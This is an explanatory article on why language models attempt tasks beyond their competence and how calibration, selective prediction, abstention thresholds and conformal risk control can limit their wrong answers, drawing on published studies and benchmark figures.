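# The gap between what language models will accept and what they can do well

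## Why language models accept tasks they cannot do

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict how a text continues, using a very large collection of documents. During post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. People use the resulting systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, to answer questions, write software and do research that would take a person hours.

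Language models usually attempt tasks they cannot do, and a failed attempt often reads much like a successful one, so users cannot tell from the request or the reply where a model's ability ends. Researchers have tried asking models to state how likely they are to be right, building detectors for unfamiliar input, training models to decline, and adding a component that sends hard requests to a stronger model or to a person. All of these methods need some estimate of whether a particular task will go well, and researchers do not yet know to what extent a model can produce that estimate itself.

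In 2021, before today's chatbots, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Its fourth principle, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output. To apply this principle, designers must be able to specify those conditions, which nobody can do for a language model.

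### Accepted tasks and competent tasks

Much ordinary software rejects input it cannot process. A program that reads dates returns an error for "31 February" because a programmer wrote a rule for what counts as a date. The rule does not check whether a date is true, so the program will accept a wrong birthday, but its only job is to read dates, and it can do that for every input it accepts.

A classifier built for one narrow job usually has no such rule. For example, a classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant will accept any image of the right size, even a photograph of a dog, and return one of those two labels, because the probabilities it assigns to them must add up to 100%. Users are protected because they know what the classifier is for, so a clinic will only give it photographs of skin lesions.

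A language model can take any text as input, up to a limit on length, whether it is a sensible question, an order that contradicts itself, or a request for a program that no one has managed to write. The output is also text, so a reply to an impossible request has the same form as a reply to an easy one. Companies offer the models as general assistants, so users have no job description to check a task against.

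It helps to keep two sets of tasks apart. The accepted tasks are those that a system attempts when someone asks. Its competence is the set of tasks on which it succeeds at least as often as its user requires. In symbols, if p(x) is the probability that the system completes task x, and r is the success rate the user needs, then competence at level r consists of every x for which p(x) ≥ r. For the date reader the two sets are the same. A language model accepts nearly everything, whatever r may be, while its competence shrinks as r rises. (Developers do train models to refuse some harmful requests, but that has to do with harm and not with ability.)

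A low r is acceptable to someone who wants ten slogans to choose from, but not to someone who automates medical exams. *Beyond accuracy* evaluated twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessment and ran each model three times. Several models were close to 100% accurate on the runs they completed but failed entirely on another run, so their rate of usable results was far lower. If each model had been run only once, these models could have ranked among the best.

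Competence also varies widely between kinds of work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents, models that carry out many steps of computer work on their own, completed research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. The agents take on both kinds of work, although a user who needs a 75% success rate would consider them competent only at monitoring, and a user who needs 90% would consider them competent at neither.

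The range of tasks that models can do well also changes over time. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Some of the rise could therefore come from people learning what the agents can do, but in either case a list of suitable tasks drawn up in March would have been a poor guide by the autumn.

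### Where the willingness comes from

Language models accept tasks they cannot do partly because of how they generate text. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it, and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the reply. No step in this loop checks whether the model can do the task, and no input makes the loop return an error. The model writes "I don't know" only if those tokens come out likely enough. Kalai and Vempala note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that gives every string some positive probability will sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods.

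That explains why there is always a reply, but not why the reply tends to be a confident answer when an admission of ignorance would be just as easy to generate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation, with one part about pretraining and the other about what happens afterwards.

The pretraining part shows that errors arise even from training text that contains none. Imagine a yes-or-no test in which the task is to say whether a plausible statement is valid. Half of the statements come from the (error-free) training text, and half are false ones drawn at random. Any pretrained language model can serve as a test-taker: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

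error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right; a birthday has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, is a rough measure of miscalibration, meaning disagreement between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies. It compares how much of the model's own output lies above the 1/|E| line with how much of the real text does. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its training score, and training would tend to find that improvement. With both corrections small, the inequality has a plain meaning. A model that cannot tell true statements from false ones in some area will produce false ones there.

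The result sets a minimum expected error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the expected rate of false answers about birthdays after pretraining is at least 20%. The idea goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item will be new.

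False answers are avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Like the date reader, it would accept exactly the tasks it can do well. But pretraining rewards breadth, and this system would be a very bad model of language, because the inequality implies that a model that makes no errors must have a large δ.

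Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores models works against this. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for declining to answer. Suppose a model taking a 1,000-question test is sure to get 700 right and has a 10% chance on each of the rest. Guessing on the rest raises its expected score from 70% to 73%, but it also adds about 270 wrong answers that the model would have avoided by declining to answer.

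Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. The exception was WildBench, where a language model marks replies on a ten-point scale, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing falsehoods. The nine include SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair. An agent that reports it cannot find the fault scores the same as one that submits a broken repair. The incentive to guess therefore applies to the long practical tasks for which people now use agents, as well as to trivia questions.

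Training on human feedback has a similar effect. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading and adds that such training rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that developers have usually penalised hedged answers, and that some have set out to build models that are "never evasive".

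The arithmetic of guessing is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that it explains how actual models behave. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the prominence of the benchmarks, and they do not report an experiment in which changed scoring made a model guess less. They propose that each question on the main benchmarks state how confident a model should be before answering, and that wrong answers lose points to match. This would give models a reason to abstain, but they would still need to know when to do so, which may be harder to achieve. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten fairly small models to estimate, before answering multiple-choice questions, how likely they were to get each one right. Without special training, the estimates had almost no correlation with actual accuracy (0.04). Larger models may well do better, but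 a model with estimates this poor would abstain on the wrong questions however the benchmark was scored.

Kalai and colleagues also concede that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious and does not account for requests whose meaning depends on something the user left out, as when someone asks about phones and means landlines. Giving a model a search engine reduces false answers but does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search finds nothing useful.

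### What happened as models grew

The best-known measurement of the tendency to answer, published by Zhou and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM project. The tasks were sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting data. The researchers worded each request in fifteen ways and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. They also rated every task by how often people expected an average person to fail at it.

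Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and often answered wrongly instead. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. For LLaMA and BLOOM, the study could compare tuned models with untuned ones with the same pretraining, and the tuned models avoided far fewer questions and were wrong much more often. This is probably the closest thing to direct evidence that tuning, and not just size, makes models willing to answer.

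Models mostly did not decline more often as tasks got harder. They also made mistakes on easy tasks, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that handles additions of fifty digits or more but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", though it may succeed if the user types the same sum with a plus sign. A user who had seen the model get the long additions right would have no reason to check the short one.

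However, "avoidance" covered any output that was not an answer, including text that wandered off topic. Untuned models produced a lot of such text without declining to answer. Much of the avoidance that disappeared with tuning was this kind of failure, which users could easily spot. Among the tuned models, more of the remaining avoidance consisted of the model saying it did not know, which Zhou and colleagues count as a positive though inconsistent trend.

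Models have become much more capable since then. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, and current agents do both. By 2025, reasoning already made a visible difference on small tasks. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 over ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. An agent can finish nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, which are much harder than anagrams.

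Models' readiness to answer seems to have changed less than their skill. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though it was asked to answer only if it knew. In 2026, Yax and colleagues still describe language models as trained to always produce an answer. This evidence is much weaker than a repeat of the 2024 measurements on current models would be, but it suggests that more skilled models still have the same tendency.

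### Telling a good forecast from a useless one

If a model does not reliably decline tasks it cannot do, its user needs other information, such as an estimate of the model's chance of success on each task. These estimates can be good or bad in more than one way. The table shows the estimates of three imaginary forecasters for ten tasks, five of which succeeded.

| Task | Outcome | Flat | Graded | Inflated |
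|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | success | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | success | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | success | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | success | 50% | 20% | 95% |
| 6 | failure | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| 7 | failure | 50% | 20% | 85% |
| 8 | failure | 50% | 20% | 85% |
| 9 | failure | 50% | 20% | 85% |
| 10 | failure | 50% | 20% | 85% |
| **Overconfidence** | | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
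| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the things it gives an 80% chance happen. The flat forecaster is calibrated because it gives every task a 50% chance and half of them succeed. The graded forecaster is also calibrated, because four of the five tasks it gives 80% succeed, as does one of the five it gives 20%. Overconfidence is the amount by which average predicted success exceeds average actual success. The inflated forecaster predicts 90% on average but only 50% of the tasks succeed, so its overconfidence is 0.40.

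Expected calibration error is a finer check. Forecasts are grouped into bins, here ten percentage points wide, and the error is the average gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the forecasts. The inflated forecaster is off by 0.05 in one bin and 0.85 in the other, for an average of 0.45. Unlike overconfidence, this measure also counts forecasts that are too low.

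Discrimination is a different property, the ability to give successes higher scores than failures. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better.

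The flat forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing tasks. It gives all ten tasks the same probability, so any cut-off accepts all of them or none. Anyone who applies a published average to each new task is forecasting in the same way. OpenAI's 79% for monitoring training runs may be an accurate average, but it doesn't show which runs the agent will misjudge.

The inflated forecaster has the worst calibration error and the worst Brier score of the three, yet a cut-off at 90% separates its successes from its failures without a mistake. Finding that cut-off requires a record of past outcomes. A user who needed three successes in four and took the forecaster's 85% at face value would accept every failure on the list. Discrimination is enough to rank tasks, but comparing a single task with a required success rate also requires calibration.

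### What users can tell from the reply

Users seldom see any such number, and judge by the text instead. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well that works. In the first set of experiments, 122 people in the United States, mostly without expertise in the subjects, read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. For comparison, the researchers measured each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen answer or, for trivia, to the judgement that its answer was true.

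The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. In a second set of experiments, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People may overestimate chatbots less in everyday use than they did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, which spread its questions evenly across levels of model confidence and so left the models with an accuracy of only 50% to 63%. This selection does not as easily explain why people struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the same questions gave the models' internal confidence ample room to separate the two. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to check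 model outputs. Participants often marked wrong answers as correct, and only easy sums and a range of anagrams, which are simple to check, came close to being safe.

Models can convey some of the lost information by stating how confident they are. Steyvers and colleagues had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then analysed the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the participants' own answers did not improve. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

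## Answering only above a confidence threshold

People struggle to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, so it would help if the system withheld doubtful answers. One way is to compute a confidence score for each answer and show only those that score above a threshold. Researchers call this selective prediction.

A selective predictor has two parts. The predictor f produces an answer f(x) to a task x, and the selector g compares a score s(x) with a threshold τ:

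g(x) = 1 (give the answer) if s(x) ≥ τ
g(x) = 0 (abstain) if s(x) < τ

The score might be the probability the model assigned to its answer, or the share of repeated attempts that led to the same answer. The selector works the same way with any score, but it selects poorly if the score is a bad guide to whether the answer is correct.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out how a pattern-recognition system should trade off errors against rejected inputs. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener put the problem in its modern form in 2010, and Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

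Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, give the standard definitions of the two quantities that matter:

coverage = E[g(x)]
selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here E is an average over tasks, y is the correct answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is therefore the share of tasks the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

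Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score tends to be higher for correct answers, lowers selective risk too. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk r(c) against coverage c. The area under it, AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc, summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better.

Suppose a system sorts 1,000 questions into three bands by confidence score. It gets 95% of the 500 questions in the top band right, 70% of the 300 in the middle and 30% of the 200 at the bottom. The last three columns of the table give its total points if a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention earns nothing.

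| Bands answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Points, k = 0 | Points, k = 1 | Points, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 25.5% | **745** | 490 | −20 |
| Top and middle | 80% | 14.4% | 685 | **570** | 340 |
| Top only | 50% | 5.0% | 475 | 450 | **400** |

If the order within each band is random, the AURC is about 0.097. An uninformative score would give 0.255, because the error rate would be 25.5% at every coverage. Even a perfect score, which ranked all 745 right answers above all 255 wrong ones, would give 0.036, because any coverage above 74.5% must include wrong answers. So the AURC depends on how often the system is right as well as on how well the score ranks its answers.

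### The abstention rule

The best row in the table depends on what a wrong answer costs. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p > k(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > k/(1 + k).

With k = 0, which nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use, the system should always answer. The threshold is 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. In the example, the system gets 70% of the 300 middle-band questions right, so answering them gains 120 points at k = 1 and loses 60 at k = 3.

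A limit on selective risk can lead to a different choice. A user who tolerates a 15% error rate could let the system answer the top two bands, because their combined error rate is 14.4%. But 30% of the answers in the middle band are wrong, and the combined rate stays under the limit only because the system makes fewer errors on the easier questions. The abstention rule applies to each question separately, so it better suits a user deciding whether to hand over a particular task.

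Abstaining can also be worth something, for example if a person then does the task. If it is worth v points, the threshold becomes (k + v)/(1 + k). Some kinds of error may do more harm than others. In their work on checking scientific claims, Abdaljalil and colleagues assumed that wrongly endorsing a claim does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. Their system splits a claim into conditions and compares each with the evidence. It rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and endorses it only if the evidence supports every critical condition. It then gives the verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold.

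The formula works only if p is calibrated. With scores like the inflated forecaster's, someone has to find the cut-off from past results instead.

### What current models do without a threshold

Language models can also abstain by writing that they do not know. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often they do this. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions on subjects including law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer in their own words and without tools.

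The net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it corresponds to k = 1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first on the leaderboard, with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions right, so about 12% of its responses must be wrong and about 9% must be abstentions or partial answers.

The leaderboard also lists a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not get right. This rate is easy to misread because a model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate even though few of its answers are wrong, and a model that never answers has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

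Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures for three other models as of 28 October. The table converts the published numbers into selective risk, so its entries are approximate. The last column shows the score if a wrong answer lost nine points instead of one.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Selective risk | Net score (k = 1) | Score at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
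| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% | 67 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 7% | 54 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% | 48 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 | 30 |

Fable 5.2 is the best choice if a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad, the same answers would put Argon first and Fable below a system that never answers. Fable still gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, to more than half of the questions it does not get right. Google's two models show that a strong model can avoid this, although Carbon, which answers more questions correctly than Argon, also has a higher hallucination rate (11% compared with 4%).

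The best score on this test has risen from slightly above zero in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, to 67. That rise probably understates the progress, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version.

The figures do not show which model is best at recognising its own errors, because the models answer different shares of the questions. Fable might make fewer errors than Carbon if it gave only the 62.5% of answers it was most confident in. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. The first attempts 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second attempts 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, compared with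 8% for the second, but the second might be just as accurate on the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

### Trained abstention compared with a threshold

Developers can train a model to abstain, or leave it unchanged and filter its answers with a confidence threshold. To compare the two methods fairly, Zhang and colleagues measured what share of questions each trained model answered, set the threshold so that the filtered system answered the same share, and then compared error rates. They used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

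Three training methods were tested: R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to answer "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. UCPO also uses reinforcement learning, but adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

The table gives the average error rate among answered questions. For both threshold systems, the confidence score came from a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. The last column shows results for the threshold applied to a model that had extra training on answering correctly, with no reward for abstaining.

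| Coverage set by | Model trained to abstain | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the original model did better than R-Tuning and UCPO but worse than TruthRL. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate at coverage c into parts:

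r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

In this equation, r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of answers that training corrected, minus the number it made wrong, as a share of the questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model would have got wrong. In the earlier example, answering only the questions in the top two bands withholds 200 answers, 140 of them wrong, so G_dis is 0.7. No answers change, so G_ans is 0, and the formula gives 0.255/0.8 − 0.25 × 0.7, or 14.4%.

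On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the average log-probability of the words in the answer, and 84.6% for a threshold on how much the answer's meaning varies when the model tries several times. TruthRL was no better than the second threshold at choosing when to abstain, and its remaining advantage came from getting more questions right.

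This explains why accuracy training followed by a threshold works so well, but the combination's lead over TruthRL is small and uneven. It had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, which covered three variants of TruthRL. The average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, where the error rate was about five percentage points lower. On the other two models, the combination was on average 0.3 points worse than TruthRL. Accuracy training also often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the researchers refitted the probe afterwards.

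The threshold's clearer advantage is that anyone can adjust it after training, while a trained model has one built-in level of caution. Changing the reward for abstaining had little effect on that level. The three TruthRL variants gave −0.5, 0 and +0.5 points for abstaining. By the abstention rule, a model that maximized its expected reward would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, so it would answer far fewer questions with the highest reward than with the lowest. In eight of the nine pairings of model and question set, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, it rose when it should have fallen, from 38% with the lowest reward to 46% with the highest.

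The models were fairly small and answered short factual questions. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger models or for agents. An agent's attempt can take hours, so filtering only the finished work wastes most of the effort.

### Stopping partway through an attempt

Stopping while the model is still reasoning can save some of that effort. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) re-estimate the probability of success at every token. In their setting, a right final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed amount v that reflects the value of the fallback, such as a stronger model. Under the abstention rule with k = 0, the model then continues only while the probability of success is at least v.

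The estimate comes from a probe on the model's internal activity. Davidov and colleagues trained the probe on many solutions, each labeled only by whether its final answer was right. They did not grade intermediate steps, because a model can recover from a mistake or spoil a correct partial result.

If the estimates are perfect, this rule provably earns at least as much on average as never abstaining or deciding from the question alone. It can earn less than a rule that waits until a later fixed point to decide, because some attempts that look hopeless recover.

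On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 solves 16% when it answers everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, its accuracy on the rest was 64% with stopping partway and 34% with the other methods. For a Qwen2.5 model that solves 43% of all the problems, the figures were 91% and 75%. These are large gains, but perfect selection would have given both models 100%, since each can solve more than 10% of the problems.

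Stopping partway uses more tokens than declining at the start. At a 10% abstention rate, stopping partway saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone, and at a 90% rate it saved 92% to 95% as many. The extra tokens provide information, since the question often gives little indication of where a particular attempt will go wrong.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Users often have an error limit in mind, such as 1%, and need a threshold that meets it. The standard approach is to run the system on a calibration set, a collection of tasks with known answers that played no part in training, and record each answer's confidence score and whether it was right. Users can then count how many answers pass any given threshold and how many of those are wrong.

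A small sample can have a low observed error rate by luck, so Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate will rarely exceed. They choose the loosest threshold whose bound stays below the limit. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure reports that the limit cannot be met with that model and score.

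If 299 calibration answers pass a threshold fixed in advance and all are right, we can say with 95% confidence that the selective risk at that threshold is below 1%. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of n right answers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. If one answer were wrong, 473 would be needed. Only answers that pass the threshold count, so a system with 50% coverage would need about 600 calibration tasks to get 299 of them.

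This calculation is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of successes and failures. If m of the n answers that pass are wrong, the bound is the (1 − γ) quantile of a Beta(m + 1, n − m) distribution, where γ is the permitted chance that the true error rate exceeds the bound. Dong and Shinnou also give a simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, which adds √(ln(1/γ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. When errors are rare, the Hoeffding bound needs many more answers, and the same 1% guarantee would require nearly 15,000 without an error.

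Trying many thresholds undermines the guarantee. A threshold that should fail has up to a 5% chance of passing, so someone who tries 100 and keeps the loosest that passes may well pick one that passed by luck. A simple correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each must pass at 99.95% confidence, which raises the number of error-free answers needed from 299 to 757. Dong and Shinnou use this correction in their proof but omit it from the algorithm in the same paper, so anyone who copied the algorithm would get a weaker guarantee than the one they proved.

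A less demanding solution is to choose the threshold on one set of tasks and certify it on another. Another is to test thresholds from strictest to loosest and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction because the result can be wrong only if the first unsafe threshold in that order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed conformal risk control, which limits the average of a loss that cannot grow as the threshold rises, such as the share of all tasks that the system answers wrongly. (Selective risk does not qualify, because a higher threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones.) The method picks the lowest threshold at which (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) stays within the limit, where n counts all the calibration tasks. For a 1% limit, 99 tasks without an error are enough. The number is lower because the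 guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. An unlucky set can leave a particular system above the limit.

All of these methods work with any confidence score, however it is computed. A useless score does not break the guarantee, but the system may have to abstain on every task. The methods also require future tasks to be statistically similar to the calibration tasks, which is hard to ensure for a general assistant.

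### When an average hides a group

Even when that condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. Suppose a system answers 900 easy questions with a 5% error rate and 100 hard ones with a 40% error rate. Its overall error rate is 8.5%, within a 10% limit, but people who ask hard questions get wrong answers 40% of the time. If the mix later changes to half easy and half hard, the overall rate rises to 22.5%.

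In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), Salem, Pontes and colleagues set a single threshold with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which they also call conformal risk control. When they moderately changed the mix of question groups, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

To fix this, Salem and colleagues set separate thresholds for groups arranged in a tree. The top group contains all questions, the next level divides them by topic, and the bottom level divides each topic by difficulty. The system first checks a new question against the most specific group it belongs to. If that group has no certified threshold, or the question's score does not meet it, the system tries the next group up, and it abstains if no group accepts the question. Salem and colleagues calibrate each broad group only on the questions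 that the narrower groups did not accept, since those tend to be harder.

The method also divides the permitted chance that the guarantee fails by the number of groups. With a 10% error limit and 95% confidence, one group needs 29 error-free answers, while each of five groups needs 44. This correction does not cover the 100 thresholds that the method tries within each group, so by the reasoning above, the stated guarantee is somewhat too strong.

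On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the method kept two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, within the limit in all 500 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. When the tree divided questions only by topic and not by difficulty, the failure rate returned to 11%, the same as with a single threshold in that test.

Coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points, so a system that had answered 80% of questions would answer only 43% to 58%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark, Qwen abstained on every question, and Llama's worst group exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points.

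Dividing tasks more finely makes the guarantee more specific to each user, but every group needs its own calibration answers, and no data set can certify a single new task in this way. Someone also has to define the groups beforehand, and a group nobody thought of gets no protection. The method also depends on how well the confidence score matches accuracy. The third model, Gemma-3-4B, had scores that matched poorly, and it stayed safer mainly by abstaining more.

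## Where confidence scores come from

Developers can get a confidence score by using the probabilities a model computes as it writes, asking the model about its answer, comparing repeated answers, or reading the model's internal activity. These methods differ in the resources they require and the errors they miss.

### The probability of the answer

A model computes a probability for each token it writes, so the cheapest score needs no extra work. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so some researchers use the average per token instead. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, defines both scores with logarithms, for an answer of L tokens:

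summed likelihood = Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)
average likelihood = summed likelihood / L

Summed and average log-probability scores can rank answers differently. Suppose one possible answer is a single token with probability 0.5, and another has three tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. The summed score is higher for the short answer, because the long answer's total probability is only 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.32. The average score is higher for the long answer, because the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.69.

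*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) notes that both scores mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that always places the Eiffel Tower in Paris may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". A false answer can also be very probable. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 784 factual questions. The typical token had a probability of about 90% in correct answers and 86% in incorrect ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily. In the five wrong answers with the highest scores, it was about 95%.

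Reasoning before answering can make the score harder to interpret. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and fitted a formula that combined six confidence signals. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability counted towards correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. For the larger model, it counted against correctness in both modes. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning fixes the answer before the model writes it down, so the probability mostly reflects how firmly the answer was fixed.

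### Asking the model

A user can also ask for a percentage. This adds only a few tokens and works in any chat window, but the percentages often give little information about whether the model is right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters how likely they were to answer each question correctly. On trivia, the AUROC of the stated percentages was between 0.50 and 0.64. Llama 3.1 8B stayed within 0.002 of 0.5 on four of the six sets of questions, as it would if it gave nearly the same percentage every time. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.91 on simple sums.

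Self-verification asks a narrower question. The model first answers, then receives its own answer with a request to judge it as "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True" as the next token, relative to "False":

P(True) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the raw scores the model gives the two words before converting them to probabilities. The method requires a second pass through the model.

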